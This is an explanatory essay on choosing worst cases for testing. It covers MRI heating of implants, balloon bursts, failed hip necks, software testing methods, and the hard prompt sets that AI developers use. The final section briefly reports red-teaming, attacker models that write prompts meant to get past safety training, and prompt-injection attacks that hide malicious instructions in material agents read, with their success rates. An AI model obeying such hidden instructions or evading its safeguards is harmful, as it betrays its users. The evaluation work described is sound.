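Suppose a company sold all these wires and tested only the shortest and the longest. At 1.5 T this would work well, because the longest wire's heating is close to the peak. At 3 T the hotter of the two would reach only 13% of the peak, so the company would underestimate the heating of its 23 cm wire by a factor of eight. One more test halfway between the extremes, at about 27 cm, would have shown 94% of the peak.

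### Predicting the resonant length

An engineer who knows about resonance might test only the wire closest to the resonant length, but this requires predicting that length accurately. Bardwell Speltz and colleagues compared several predictions with their measurements.

| Source of the wavelength | Predicted worst length at 1.5 T | Predicted worst length at 3 T |
|---|---|---|
| The surrounding gel | 17 cm | 10 cm |
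| Water | 26 cm | 13 cm |
| The insulated wire itself | 44 cm | 23 cm |
| Measured | About 45 cm | About 21 cm |

Some MRI safety texts quote 26 and 13 cm, the lengths given by the water calculation. *A narrative review of current and emerging MRI safety issues*, written for scanner operators, lists similar ranges of 25–30 and 10–15 cm. These figures are much too short for the insulated wires because plastic insulation lengthens the wavelength along the wire. According to the formula, an engineer who tested the 26 cm wire at 1.5 T as the worst case would see only two thirds of the peak heating. Under the model, thicker insulation would move the peak to still longer wires, so the engineer has to include insulation among the features that affect heating.

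In one of the simplest models, heating rises with the square of the wire's length regardless of the wavelength, so longer wires always heat more. This model matched the 1.5 T measurements fairly well, with a typical error of 6.8 °C, because hardly any of the wires were longer than the resonant length. At 3 T, where many were, its typical error was 22.8 °C. A company with data only from 1.5 T could therefore have had good experimental support for a rule that fails at 3 T.

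### Spinal implants

The wires were laboratory samples, but Heinrich, Reinhold and colleagues (2020), in *MRI following scoliosis surgery?*, found a similar pattern in real implants. Surgeons treat a curved spine with pairs of metal rods held by screws. The researchers tested pairs in six lengths from 130 to 430 mm, with and without metal links between the rods. They measured each of the 12 configurations three times in each of two scanners, for a total of 72 measurements.

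At 3 T, the 200 mm implant heated significantly more than the 130, 300, 400 and 430 mm ones, but length made no significant difference at 1.5 T. The evidence that the 200 mm implant heated more is strong for the comparison with the 430 mm implant (p < 0.001) but weaker for the 130 mm one (p = 0.027), because the researchers compared 15 pairs of lengths and some could appear to differ by chance. The longer implants also had more screws, so length may not be the only cause.

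A bracketed test of the 130 and 430 mm implants would have missed the hottest length, 200 mm. Adding one intermediate size might not have been enough, because the 260 mm implant was about as hot as the 200 mm one but the 300 mm implant was no hotter than the shortest. Implants without links were hotter on average, which was unexpected because linking the rods creates a closed electrical loop that can increase heating. Testing the four corners (the shortest and longest lengths, with and without links) would have revealed the effect of the links but not the peak at 200 mm.

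In this case, missing the peak would have done no harm. The largest rise in any of the tests was 1.3 °C, and the FDA does not ask companies to justify rises of up to 2 °C in *Testing and Labeling Medical Devices for Safety in the Magnetic Resonance* (2021).

Length may also be a poor guide for much smaller implants. In *Retrospective Analysis of Data in RF Heating Tests*, Song, Iacono and colleagues looked at 55 small implants in submissions to the FDA and found no clear relationship between length and heating. Their data give little support for testing the longest implant on the assumption that it heats the most.

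### How the FDA and ASTM deal with resonance

The FDA's *Assessment of Radiofrequency-Induced Heating in the Magnetic Resonance (MR) Environment* (2016) warns that heating can change significantly when an implant's length changes by a tenth of a wavelength. It therefore recommends assessing lengths in steps of about 5 cm at 1.5 T and 2.4 cm at 3 T. For the wires, 2.4 cm steps would require testing more than 20 lengths, and according to the formula at least one would reach 99% of the peak.

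Implants with several parts are harder to assess. The FDA says that companies can't identify the worst screw by length alone, so they should consider every screw length, hole and possible direction. The number of combinations grows quickly. An implant with three dimensions and 100 options for each has a million versions.

The FDA suggests reducing this number in two stages. The company first finds out which dimensions matter. One simple way is to test each dimension at its minimum and maximum while keeping the others at their averages. If a dimension changes the heating by less than 5%, the company may be able to justify fixing it at one value.

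This first stage can miss a peak in the middle. According to the wire formula, wires of 13 and 33 cm differ in heating by only about 2% at 3 T. If those were the shortest and longest versions, the company would conclude that length hardly affects heating, although a 23 cm wire would heat about 50% more than either. The FDA's advice on length steps guards against this mistake, but heating could also peak at a middle value of another dimension.

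In the second stage, the company simulates a random sample of the remaining combinations. The FDA's example is a plate, 50 to 250 mm long with 5 to 20 screws, that holds a broken bone together. The company simulates 400 random versions and reports the 99th percentile of the heating. The sample size comes from the formula N = 4/ε², where ε is the acceptable uncertainty in the average heating, here 10%.

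Patients are more at risk from the hottest versions than from the average one. But a random sample of 400 versions has about a 98% chance of including at least one of the hottest 1%, even if the company doesn't know where in the range those versions are. A few rare versions could still be much hotter than anything in the sample.

ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Measurement of Radio Frequency Induced Heating* (2019) calls for companies to assess all relevant configurations and orientations of a multi-part implant. They can use preliminary tests or computer modelling to find the worst one, and if several heat up by similar amounts, pilot studies can cut the list to a manageable size. These studies can be quick because the FDA, which normally wants the temperature rise over 15 minutes, accepts about two minutes for comparing configurations. One round of all 12 spinal implants would then take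 24 minutes of exposure instead of three hours.

The implant version that heats up most in an MRI scanner may not be the worst for other MRI hazards. The FDA says that the magnet typically pulls hardest on the version with the most magnetic material, and that companies may have to experiment to find the version it twists most. When heating depends on a very large number of variables, such as all the paths a lead might take through the body, the FDA accepts a percentile based on risk instead of a single worst case.

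### Manufacturing and assembly

ASTM warns that manufacturing differences between sizes can make another size the worst, even if engineers correctly calculate which design is worst. That size may have an unusually thin wall, or its quality may vary more.

In the family of balloons from the burst example, the 3 mm balloon has the highest stress at its rated pressure. Suppose the material breaks at 250 MPa. The average 3 mm balloon then bursts at about 33 atmospheres, or 1.4 times its rating of 24, and the average 7 mm balloon at about 14, or 1.8 times its rating of 8. The stress calculation is correct, because the 3 mm balloon has the smaller margin relative to its rating. But if burst pressure has a standard deviation of 3 atmospheres among the 7 mm balloons and 2 among the 3 mm balloons, about 2% of the 7 mm balloons burst below their rated pressure, compared with only a few in a million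 of the 3 mm balloons.

A pilot study of every balloon size could show that the wrong size was chosen as the worst case, but it would need more than a few balloons per size. With five balloons, the true standard deviation could easily be more than twice the measured one. Comparing average burst pressures would confirm the wrong choice.

ASTM also warns that a device with several components can fail somewhere the calculation did not cover. Suppose the seal on the 7 mm balloon leaks at 9 atmospheres. The finished catheter then has a margin of only 12.5% over its rating, compared with 37% for the 3 mm balloon, even though the 7 mm balloon itself is strong. Pressurising finished catheters of every diameter until they fail, and recording where each one fails, would reveal the weak seal, whereas a more accurate calculation of stress in the balloon would not.

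### Hip implants that broke at a joint

Artificial hips have also failed at a joint between components. In a modular hip, the surgeon chooses a separate neck during the operation and fits it into a stem inside the thigh bone. This lets the surgeon adjust the angle and position of the hip, but it adds a joint that a one-piece implant doesn't have.

Grupp, Weik and colleagues (2010) describe one such design, the Metha hip made by their employer, Aesculap, in *Modular titanium alloy neck adapter failures in hip replacement*. Surgeons implanted about 5,000 of these hips with titanium necks between August 2004 and November 2006. Sixty-eight of the necks had failed by the end of 2008, after two years on average. The affected patients weighed 102 kg on average, and all but one were men.

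Tiny movements inside the joint wore away the protective layer on the titanium and started small cracks, which grew with repeated loading until the necks broke. Bone particles that got into the joint during surgery could make this worse. In laboratory tests, particles roughly tripled the movement on one side of a titanium neck, from 6 to 18 thousandths of a millimetre.

The researchers then loaded the necks repeatedly with 3,800 newtons, to represent a heavy or active patient. The necks survived 10 million cycles with clean joints but failed after about 3 million with bone particles in the joint. The difference came from a condition of use, so testing more sizes with clean joints would probably not have revealed it.

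The titanium necks also met an international standard, ISO 7206-8, which required 5 million cycles at 2,300 newtons. That load is only about 2.3 times the average weight of the patients whose implant necks broke. Grupp and colleagues ran a harsher recognised test at 5,340 newtons, using the smallest stem and a 130° neck as a worst case. The titanium necks failed after an average of 2.45 million of the intended 10 million cycles, while cobalt-chromium necks lasted 20 million. These results don't show which tests the titanium design had passed before surgeons started using it, so it isn't a confirmed case of a company choosing the wrong worst case.

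The angle of the neck did appear to matter. Of the 68 failures, 45 involved the 130° neck, 23 the 135° neck and none the 140° neck, as an engineer might expect if a lower angle bends the neck more. The effect of the length of the head (the ball on top of the neck) is less clear. A longer head should also increase the bending, but the longest heads accounted for only 6 failures and the medium ones for 22. To know which length had the highest failure rate, the company would need the operational profile, in this case how many heads of each length surgeons had implanted.

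Monitoring after release did catch the problem, and Aesculap switched to cobalt-chromium necks after the third failure, but thousands of patients already had titanium ones. Other failures can take much longer to appear. *Dual Modular Titanium Alloy Femoral Stem Failure Mechanisms and Suggested Clinical Approaches* includes a case in which another manufacturer's neck broke 15.5 years after surgery.

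The usual sample sizes might not have helped much either. Even if a test had reproduced everything that happens in patients, including the 1.4% failure rate, all 59 necks in a sample would still have passed about 44% of the time. A 1.4% failure rate is also well within what a 95/95 requirement allows. A company that considers this rate unacceptable for a hip implant needs a stricter requirement as well as the right worst case.

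### How often do engineers choose wrongly?

We can't estimate from these cases how often worst-case selection fails, because we don't know how many decisions they came from. When engineers choose correctly, the result is usually an ordinary test report that nobody outside the company reads. A broken implant is much more likely to lead to a published paper.

Many wrong choices also go unnoticed. If a company tests the second-worst size and the worst size is good enough anyway, nobody has a reason to investigate. The spinal implants would have been an example if their manufacturer had tested only the shortest and longest. Published failures therefore leave out both correct choices and harmless mistakes.

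Such mistakes are even harder to find in drug stability testing, because a bracketed study leaves out the intermediate strengths and bottle sizes. Only a full study, or later testing of the products on sale, could show that an intermediate was less stable than both extremes. The 100 ml bottle that let in the most moisture was an invented example, so it shows how this could happen but isn't evidence that it has.

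Studies do sometimes report successes. In the factorial study by Pavčnik and colleagues, accelerated tests identified the right worst case for all three products. But three correct choices are very little evidence. Even if the products were a random sample, the true error rate could be as high as 63% under the zero-failure rule.

A company could measure how often its engineers pick the wrong worst case by having them write down their choice before a study that tests every configuration, then comparing it with the results. To claim with 95% confidence that they choose correctly at least 95% of the time, it would need 59 randomly selected choices without a mistake. Checking each choice would require testing the whole family of products, which worst-case selection is meant to avoid.

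## Can tests chosen to find faults also show that software is reliable?

Software engineers have argued for decades over a version of the balloon maker's problem. A program has far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so testers often choose the ones they expect to cause failures. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) calls this debug testing and distinguishes it from operational testing. Debug testers look for faults so that programmers can fix them, whereas operational testers draw inputs at random from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs expected from users, to estimate how often the program will fail in use.

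An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein. To test its software, a debug tester might enter the highest dose the pump accepts, or unplug it halfway through. An operational tester would replay a random sample of nurses' real sessions, most of them routine. If 3 of 1,000 replayed sessions fail, the failure rate in use is about 0.3%. The same result from debug tests would show that the pump has at least one fault, but not how often nurses will run into it.

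Few companies rely on operational testing. The Cleanroom development method does, and it generally drops debug testing. Its supporters argue that operational tests find the faults that matter most, because the faults users meet most often are also the most likely to turn up in the sample. According to Frankl and colleagues, experienced developers of software such as flight controls find the idea of giving up debug testing deeply disturbing.

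### Dividing the inputs into groups

In partition testing, testers divide the inputs into groups that they expect the program to treat alike, then try one or more from each group. For the pump, the groups might be low, normal and high doses, each on mains and on battery power. ASTM similarly groups balloon sizes by shared features. If either all the inputs in each group failed or none did, one test per group would find every fault.

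Duran and Ntafos (1984) compared partition testing with the same number of tests drawn at random. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) repeats their simulation. Each group of inputs had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all its inputs, and otherwise failed less than 4.9% of the time. With 25 groups and one test in each, partition testing found a failure 75% of the time and random testing 66%. The gap was this small even though the setup should favor partition testing, since a single test almost always exposes a group that fails on nearly all its inputs. Random testing could match partition testing by using 32 tests instead of 25, which might take less effort than working out the groups.

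Hamlet and Taylor varied the number of groups, the number of tests and the failure rates, but random testing was always at least 80% as effective in this model. They noted that the simulated programs failed about 4% of the time on average, much more often than released software should.

According to Frankl and colleagues, both Hamlet and Taylor and a mathematical analysis by Weyuker and Jeng (1991) showed that the comparison depends on how far the groups concentrate the failures. If a program fails at rate θ in use, n random tests all pass with probability (1 − θ)^n, as in the zero-failure rule, and otherwise they find a failure. If the tester instead runs n_i tests in group i, which fails at rate θ_i, the probability of finding at least one failure is

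1 − (1 − θ_1)^n_1 × (1 − θ_2)^n_2 × …

Suppose a program fails on 2% of inputs in use, and the testers can run only 20 tests. They divide the inputs into a rare group, which makes up 10% of use, and a common group, which makes up the other 90%. The table shows the chance of finding a failure.

| Where the failures are | 20 random tests | 10 tests in each group | 2 tests in the rare group, 18 in the common group |
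|---|---|---|---|
| All in the rare group | 33% | 89% | 36% |
| Spread evenly | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| All in the common group | 33% | 20% | 33% |

Testing the rare group heavily helps only if the failures are in that group. Dividing the tests in proportion to use is never worse than random testing, but is rarely much better.

Hamlet and Taylor similarly concluded from further simulations that partition testing gains its advantage by testing more heavily where failures are likely. They proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code that the least experienced programmer wrote, that has failed before, that changed late in the project, or that makes its designer uneasy. This is close to worst-case selection, but it relies on programmers' worries instead of a stress calculation.

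They thought partition testing did little to show that a program is reliable. Passing one test in each of 100 groups is about as strong evidence of reliability as passing 100 random tests. Under the zero-failure rule, passing 100 random tests gives 99% confidence only that the program fails less than about 4.5% of the time. To claim with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses, testers would need to run about 4.6 million random inputs without a failure.

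### Which kind of testing delivers the better program?

Earlier researchers had mostly compared how often each method finds at least one failure. Frankl and colleagues thought it more useful to compare how reliable the program is once programmers have fixed everything the testers found.

Their model assumes, for simplicity, that each test is a single independent input and that the same input always gives the same result. It also assumes that testers notice every failure and that each fix completely removes one fault without adding another. A fault here means the set of inputs that a fix corrects. Frankl and colleagues prefer to call this a failure region, because two programmers may fix the same failure differently and disagree about what the fault was.

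Let q_i be the probability that an input in use triggers fault i, and d_i the probability that a debug test triggers it. The fault survives T debug tests with probability (1 − d_i)^T, and if it survives, it adds q_i to the failure rate. The expected failure rate after testing and fixing is therefore

debug testing: Σ q_i·(1 − d_i)^T

operational testing: Σ q_i·(1 − q_i)^T

If the program has only one fault, debug testing is better whenever d is larger than q. Suppose users trigger the fault 0.1% of the time (q) and debug tests trigger it 2% of the time (d). After 100 tests, the expected failure rate is 0.013% with debug testing and 0.090% with operational testing. A debug test may cost more to design, but in this example it would be better value even at almost 20 times the price of an operational test.

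When a program has many faults, debug testing can find most of them but improve reliability only a little. Suppose a program has one serious fault, which is triggered in 1% of uses but only 0.1% of debug tests. It also has 20 trivial faults, each triggered in one in a million uses but 2% of debug tests. After 200 debug tests, testers will have found about 20 of the 21 faults, but the expected failure rate will have dropped only from 1.00% to 0.82%. If they had run 200 operational tests instead, they would probably have found only the serious fault, and the expected failure rate would be 0.14%. Frankl and colleagues call this kind of situation the "debugger's nightmare".

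They also show that good instincts may not be enough. In one example, a program has one large fault that users trigger 1% of the time and five small ones that users trigger 0.1% of the time each, so its failure rate is 1.5%. The testers have six tests and want to cut that rate to 1% or less. The debug testers aim one test at each fault, with a 1% chance of hitting the large one. The table shows the debug testers' results at different levels of skill.

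| Kind of testing | Chance of finding any fault | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | 9% | 6% |
| Debug, finding each small fault 100% of the time | 100% | 100% |
| Debug, finding each small fault 70% of the time | 99.8% | 18% |
| Debug, finding each small fault 50% of the time | 97% | 4% |

The debug testers in the last row almost always find a fault, yet they reach the target less often than the operational testers. To reach it, they have to find either all five small faults or the large one, and they get only one try at the large one, while operational testers get six. On average, the debug testers' program still has a slightly lower failure rate, 1.24% compared with 1.44%.

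Which method works better can also change as testing continues. In another example, with 20 faults, debug testing leaves a lower expected failure rate than operational testing after 400 tests (0.226% against 0.250%). The two rates are equal after about 1,300 tests, and after 10,000 tests operational testing leaves a much lower rate (0.07% against 0.19%). The debug tests are good at finding the most common fault, but once the programmers have fixed it, further debug tests rarely find any of the other 19.

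Strigini and Pizza (1998) later modeled programs of varying quality in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*. Frankl and colleagues cite preliminary results by Strigini and Pizza, which suggest that debug testing can be better on average but still carry a greater risk of delivering an unacceptably bad program.

All these comparisons treat a fault as important only if users trigger it often. A pump fault that causes a fatal dose once in a million uses may matter far more than one that blanks the screen every day, but operational testers would be unlikely to find the fatal one. Hamlet and Taylor criticize partition testing but consider it the only way to look for rare catastrophic failures.

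### Why debug testing gives no failure rate

Even if debug testing produces the better program, the testers don't know how reliable it is. The remaining failure rate depends on how often users trigger the faults that the testers missed, which debug tests don't measure. Suppose 500 debug tests of the pump pass, and the only remaining fault occurs when a nurse changes the dose while the pump is switching to battery power, which none of the tests tried. The test results would be the same whether nurses did this once a year or once an hour.

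Fixing faults makes the results still harder to interpret. A team might run 500 tests, find 40 failures, fix the causes, and run the same tests again without a failure. If the 500 tests had been chosen at random, the zero-failure rule would give a ceiling of 0.6% on the failure rate, but 40 of these tests pass only because the programmers fixed the faults they had exposed. Hamlet and Taylor warn that once programmers have corrected the faults a set of tests was designed to find, there is no reason to think those tests have any further significance.

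A run of debug tests with no failures would set an upper limit on the failure rate in use if those tests were at least as likely to fail as ordinary inputs. This is the worst-case assumption again, and debugging can make it false. In the example with 20 trivial faults, the debug tests at first fail 40% of the time, while users see a failure 1% of the time. Once the programmers have fixed those faults, users still see a failure 1% of the time, but the debug tests fail only 0.1% of the time, so they are now a tenth as likely to fail as ordinary inputs.

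Testers can avoid the problem by debugging first and then testing the final version on a fresh random sample from the operational profile. However, Frankl and colleagues say that even a rough profile requires considerable effort, and Hamlet and Taylor point out that testers can't run millions of tests without an automatic way to judge the results. For extremely reliable software, the sample would be too large to test. Debug testing may then be the only way to improve the program further, but it can't show how reliable the program has become.

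### Testing every pair of settings

Combinatorial testing is the closest software counterpart of matrixing. The tester lists the program's settings and the values each can take, then chooses a small set of tests that covers every combination of values for each small group of settings. In pairwise testing, the most common form, each pair of values from two different settings appears in at least one test.

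Suppose an infusion pump has three settings with two values each. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs.

| Test | Power | Delivery | Keypad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mains | Continuous | Locked |
| 2 | Mains | On demand | Unlocked |
| 3 | Battery | Continuous | Unlocked |
| 4 | Battery | On demand | Locked |

The three settings form three pairs (power with delivery, power with keypad, and delivery with keypad). Each pair has four combinations of values, which makes 12 to cover. Each test covers three of them without repeating any, so the four tests cover all 12. If the pump fails whenever it is on battery with the keypad unlocked, test 3 will reveal the fault, but all four tests will pass if it fails only when it is also delivering on demand.

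The savings grow quickly with the number of settings. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) describes a system with 20 controls and 10 values for each. It has 10^20 combinations, but 180 tests can cover every pair of values. The paper also gives 13 tests that cover every combination of values for any three settings in a program with ten two-valued settings. Testing every combination of all ten settings would take 1,024 tests.

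Like matrixing, pairwise testing assumes that complicated interactions are unimportant, but a software tester usually has no statistical model to estimate the results of the skipped tests. A program can work with thousands of combinations and crash on the next one, so there may be no trend to base an estimate on.

### How many settings does it take to cause a failure?

Pairwise testing is useful if most failures need only one or two conditions to trigger them. In *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, Wallace and Kuhn looked for evidence in FDA records of medical devices that manufacturers recalled between 1983 and 1997 because of software problems. None of these failures had caused a death or serious injury. Of the 383 recalls, 342 contained enough information to classify the fault, and 109 described the conditions needed to trigger it.

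Only three of the 109 failures needed more than two conditions, so tests of all pairs could have found the other 106, or 97%. For example, one ventilator could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. The most complicated failure needed four conditions: a pump had given a demand dose, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed the pump's time, and the battery was charged.

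The 97% covers only the recalls reported in enough detail. If the failures behind the other 233 had all needed three or more conditions, pairwise tests could have found only 31% of the total. That is unlikely, but simple failures are probably easier to describe, so the detailed reports may not be typical. A fault that needs many conditions may also go unnoticed for years and never lead to a recall.

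*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) compared 329 error reports from a large NASA system for managing scientific data with the results of earlier studies. In the Mozilla browser and Apache server, one or two conditions were enough to trigger more than 70% of reported failures, and no failure needed more than six. In the Remote Agent, software that planned a NASA spacecraft's operations, testing all pairs of conditions found over 80% of some types of planning bug but only about half of the bugs in the planner's engine and interfaces. Across all the software for which researchers had counted the conditions, no failure needed more than four to six.

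Kuhn and colleagues therefore suggested covering every combination of four to six settings when the software has to be dependable. This can take many tests. With 20 settings of 10 values each, they estimate that covering every combination of four takes about 20,000 tests. Covering every combination of six would take at least a million.

Later work has mostly supported the pattern. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, a summary from the US standards institute where Kuhn worked, adds a study of network security and one of an aircraft collision-avoidance module. The maximum number of interacting factors was still between four and six, but researchers had planted the errors in the collision-avoidance module. The summary calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive". NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, updated in 2024, reports that several studies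 have found every known fault this way, but says there is no guarantee of finding all defects.

Pairwise testing has also done well in practice. In each of ten commercial projects that Kuhn and colleagues describe, two small teams tested the same application, one choosing its tests by hand and the other using a pairwise tool. The pairwise teams found 2.4 times as many defects per hour and 13% more defects in total. Justin Hunter, who ran the comparison, later founded a company that sells such a tool.

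The projects did not compare pairwise tests with random ones, which may be harder to beat. In the system with 20 controls, 180 tests with randomly chosen values would cover about 84% of the pairs on average. As in Duran and Ntafos's simulation, the systematic method does better than random testing, but by less than one might expect.

### What full pairwise coverage establishes

When every pairwise test passes, each pair of chosen values has worked together at least once. If every fault depends on at most two of those values and always causes a failure when they occur together, the program has no faults within the tested range. Kuhn and colleagues describe this kind of testing as effectively equivalent to testing everything, as long as each setting has only a few values and failures don't depend on a complicated sequence of events.

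Most settings have too many values to test, so testers divide the values into groups and try one from each, which has the same problem as partition testing. A tester who tried the ventilator at flows of 3, 5 and 10 litres a minute could cover every pair and still miss the failure below 2.2. The failure that destroyed the Ariane 5 rocket needed only one condition, a higher horizontal velocity than Ariane 4's. Tests limited to Ariane 4's velocities would have missed it, however many combinations they covered.

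Pairwise coverage also can't be converted into a failure rate. In the small pump example, suppose the untested combination of battery, on-demand delivery and unlocked keypad always fails. The pump's failure rate is then 1% if nurses use that combination 1% of the time, and 60% if they use it 60% of the time. The four tests pass in both cases.

The 97% from the recall data is a share of faults, so it isn't a reliability figure either. The remaining 3% of faults could cause most of the failures if they involve settings that people use every day.

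The studies NIST lists as evidence for the four-to-six rule date from 2001 to 2016, and none is about language models, so they don't show how many features of a prompt must combine to make a model fail. A tester could describe prompts by language, topic, length and type of request, then write prompts that cover every pair of these features. But a model that answers one French question about medicine correctly may get the next one wrong, and may even answer the same question differently when asked again.

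## Can anyone say which AI prompts are hardest?

AI developers know a lot about which prompts have caused trouble in the past and build their tests around those. But they have no equivalent of the hoop-stress formula for predicting which prompts a new model will fail on. Results from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that some kinds of request stay hard from one model to the next, while others go from the hardest to among the easiest after a single update.

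### Where hard prompts come from

Some hard prompts come from people with relevant expertise. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors supported its work on mental health, for example by writing ideal responses and rating the model's actual ones. Companies also use red-teaming, in which they ask people to try to make a model misbehave. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company tested the model on challenging requests from red-teaming and real use.

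Developers also reuse prompts that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports tests of the new model, describes a test set called the Production Benchmarks. OpenAI built it around real conversations in which its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses, because its older tests had become too easy to show much progress. To test for factual errors, OpenAI uses conversations in which users of earlier models reported a mistake.

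Other prompts come from automated search. For one of the Astra tests, OpenAI told attacker models to write prompts that would get past the safety training of earlier models. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that had supplied none of Astra's training data, to check whether the training also worked against unfamiliar attacks. In another test, a model plays a user in distress and replies to whatever Astra writes, so the conversation can develop in ways that a fixed prompt wouldn't allow.

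An outside company, Gray Swan, tested Astra with 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads while it works. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI warns that error rates on its Production Benchmarks do not represent average traffic, and gives the same warning for several other tests. It mainly uses the scores to compare models, and reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol across all its evaluations with challenging prompts.

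Developers have to keep replacing these prompt sets as models improve, because a set that was hard last year may now be easy, whereas a balloon maker can use the same burst test for decades. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) introduces new, more difficult tests of the model's safeguards.

### Hard-prompt scores and real traffic

In October 2025, OpenAI published results from testing the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model on more than 1,000 challenging conversations in each of three areas. For the same update, it separately estimated how much failures had dropped in real traffic. A failure is a response that doesn't fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines for such conversations.

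| Area | Share of all messages | Compliant responses on the hard set | Drop in hard-set failures | Estimated drop in failures in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 0.01% | 27% to 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 0.05% | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.03% | 50% to 97% | 94% | About 80% |

The hard sets correctly showed that all three areas had improved. For self-harm, the improvement on the hard set was also close in size to the improvement in traffic, although the traffic figure reflects additional safeguards as well as the new model. In the other two areas, failures dropped much more on the hard sets than in traffic.

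OpenAI gives its traffic estimates only as relative changes, without the underlying failure rates. A 65% drop could mean that failures went from 40% of these conversations to 14%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The rates in traffic can't be inferred from the 8% of responses that still failed on the mental health set, because OpenAI chose those conversations for being likely to produce failures.

Even deciding what counts as a failure is difficult. Clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 responses for OpenAI found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from a newer model than from GPT-4o, but they agreed with each other about whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Engineers testing balloons rarely have this problem, because observers can easily agree on whether a balloon has burst.

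*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives absolute rates for later models. The OpenAI researchers used automated graders to label about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four versions of GPT-5. They compared these with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The table shows the share of responses to these prompts that were unsafe. Its last column shows how often GPT-5.4 produced each kind of unsafe content in traffic.

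| Kind of content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in traffic, per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 24.1% | 29.4% | 19.0% | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.7% | 15.9% | 2.1% | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4% | 16.3% | 7.7% | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Violence | 9.1% | 14.5% | 9.1% | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 5.4% | 6.6% | 3.9% | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1% | 7.2% | 4.7% | 1.3% | 3.7 |
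| Violent wrongdoing | 1.8% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 15.9 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9% | 8.7% | 0.9% | 3.4% | 12.3 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.6 |

GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the hard prompts about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content, but in traffic it produced sexual content eight times as often as violent content. The failure rate on hard prompts was about 1,200 times the rate in traffic for violence and about 60 times for sexual content. The ratios differ partly because the traffic rate depends on how often users raise a subject as well as on how well the model handles it. No single factor would convert hard-prompt failure rates into traffic rates for all nine kinds.

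Results on the hard sets also did not reliably predict whether a new model would do better or worse. The traffic rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next in 13 cases, and the hard prompts predicted the direction correctly in seven of them. Three of the six misses were for extremism, where every model's failure rate on the hard prompts was zero. Williams and colleagues also had each new model write the next response in a random sample of earlier ChatGPT conversations, and this method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 cases.

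### Do prompts have a fixed order of difficulty?

Exam designers have a standard way to put questions in order of difficulty, called item response theory. It places the people taking a test and the questions on the same scale. Applied to AI, it gives each model an ability θ and each prompt a difficulty b, and the probability that the model passes is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model has a 50% chance of passing a prompt whose difficulty equals the model's ability. The discrimination, a, controls how quickly that chance rises as ability increases. If a is the same for every prompt, the prompts have the same order of difficulty for every model, and a tester could look for the hardest prompt much as an engineer looks for the worst balloon.

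If *a* varies, the order can change even though each prompt has a fixed difficulty. Suppose prompt A has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, and prompt B has difficulty 1 and discrimination 3.

| | Weak model (θ = 0) | Strong model (θ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing prompt A | 50% | 95% |
| Chance of passing prompt B | 5% | 99.8% |

Prompt B is much harder for the weak model, but the strong model is more likely to fail prompt A. A tester who used the weak model to find the hardest prompt would pick the wrong one for the strong model.

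The October 2025 update allows a rough check of the simplest version of the theory, in which a is the same for every prompt. In that version, moving to a better model multiplies the odds of passing (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) by the same factor for every prompt. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives before-and-after scores for 13 sets of hard prompts. The odds rose by a factor of 1.3 for threatening harassment, 33 for mental health and 40 for emotional reliance, and fell slightly for extremism. The scores are averages over many prompts, so the factors wouldn't match exactly even if the theory were true, but differences this large are hard to reconcile with a single ability.

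The order of the sets changed too. Mental health went from the hardest of the 13 to the tenth hardest, and emotional reliance from the second hardest to the easiest. OpenAI had worked specifically on both. The order of the other 11 sets hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would mean an identical order). Across all 13, the correlation was 0.25.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a similar mix of gains and losses. The new model did better than Claude Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. It also gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In item response theory with one ability, a better model does at least as well on every prompt if a is positive. If these differences aren't due to chance, the theory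 must therefore include several abilities, and no single order of difficulty then applies to all models.

Other results suggest that the order of difficulty can be fairly stable. Harassment was the hardest set for all four GPT-5 models in the earlier table. OpenAI's Astra system card gives five models' scores on HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions, and on a more difficult version, HealthBench Hard. They scored between 55.8 and 58.3 on the ordinary version and between 31.5 and 36.6 on the hard one. Every model scored at least 21 points lower on the hard version, so prompts that are hard for one of these models seem to be hard for the others too. But all five come from the same company, which probably trains them in similar ways.

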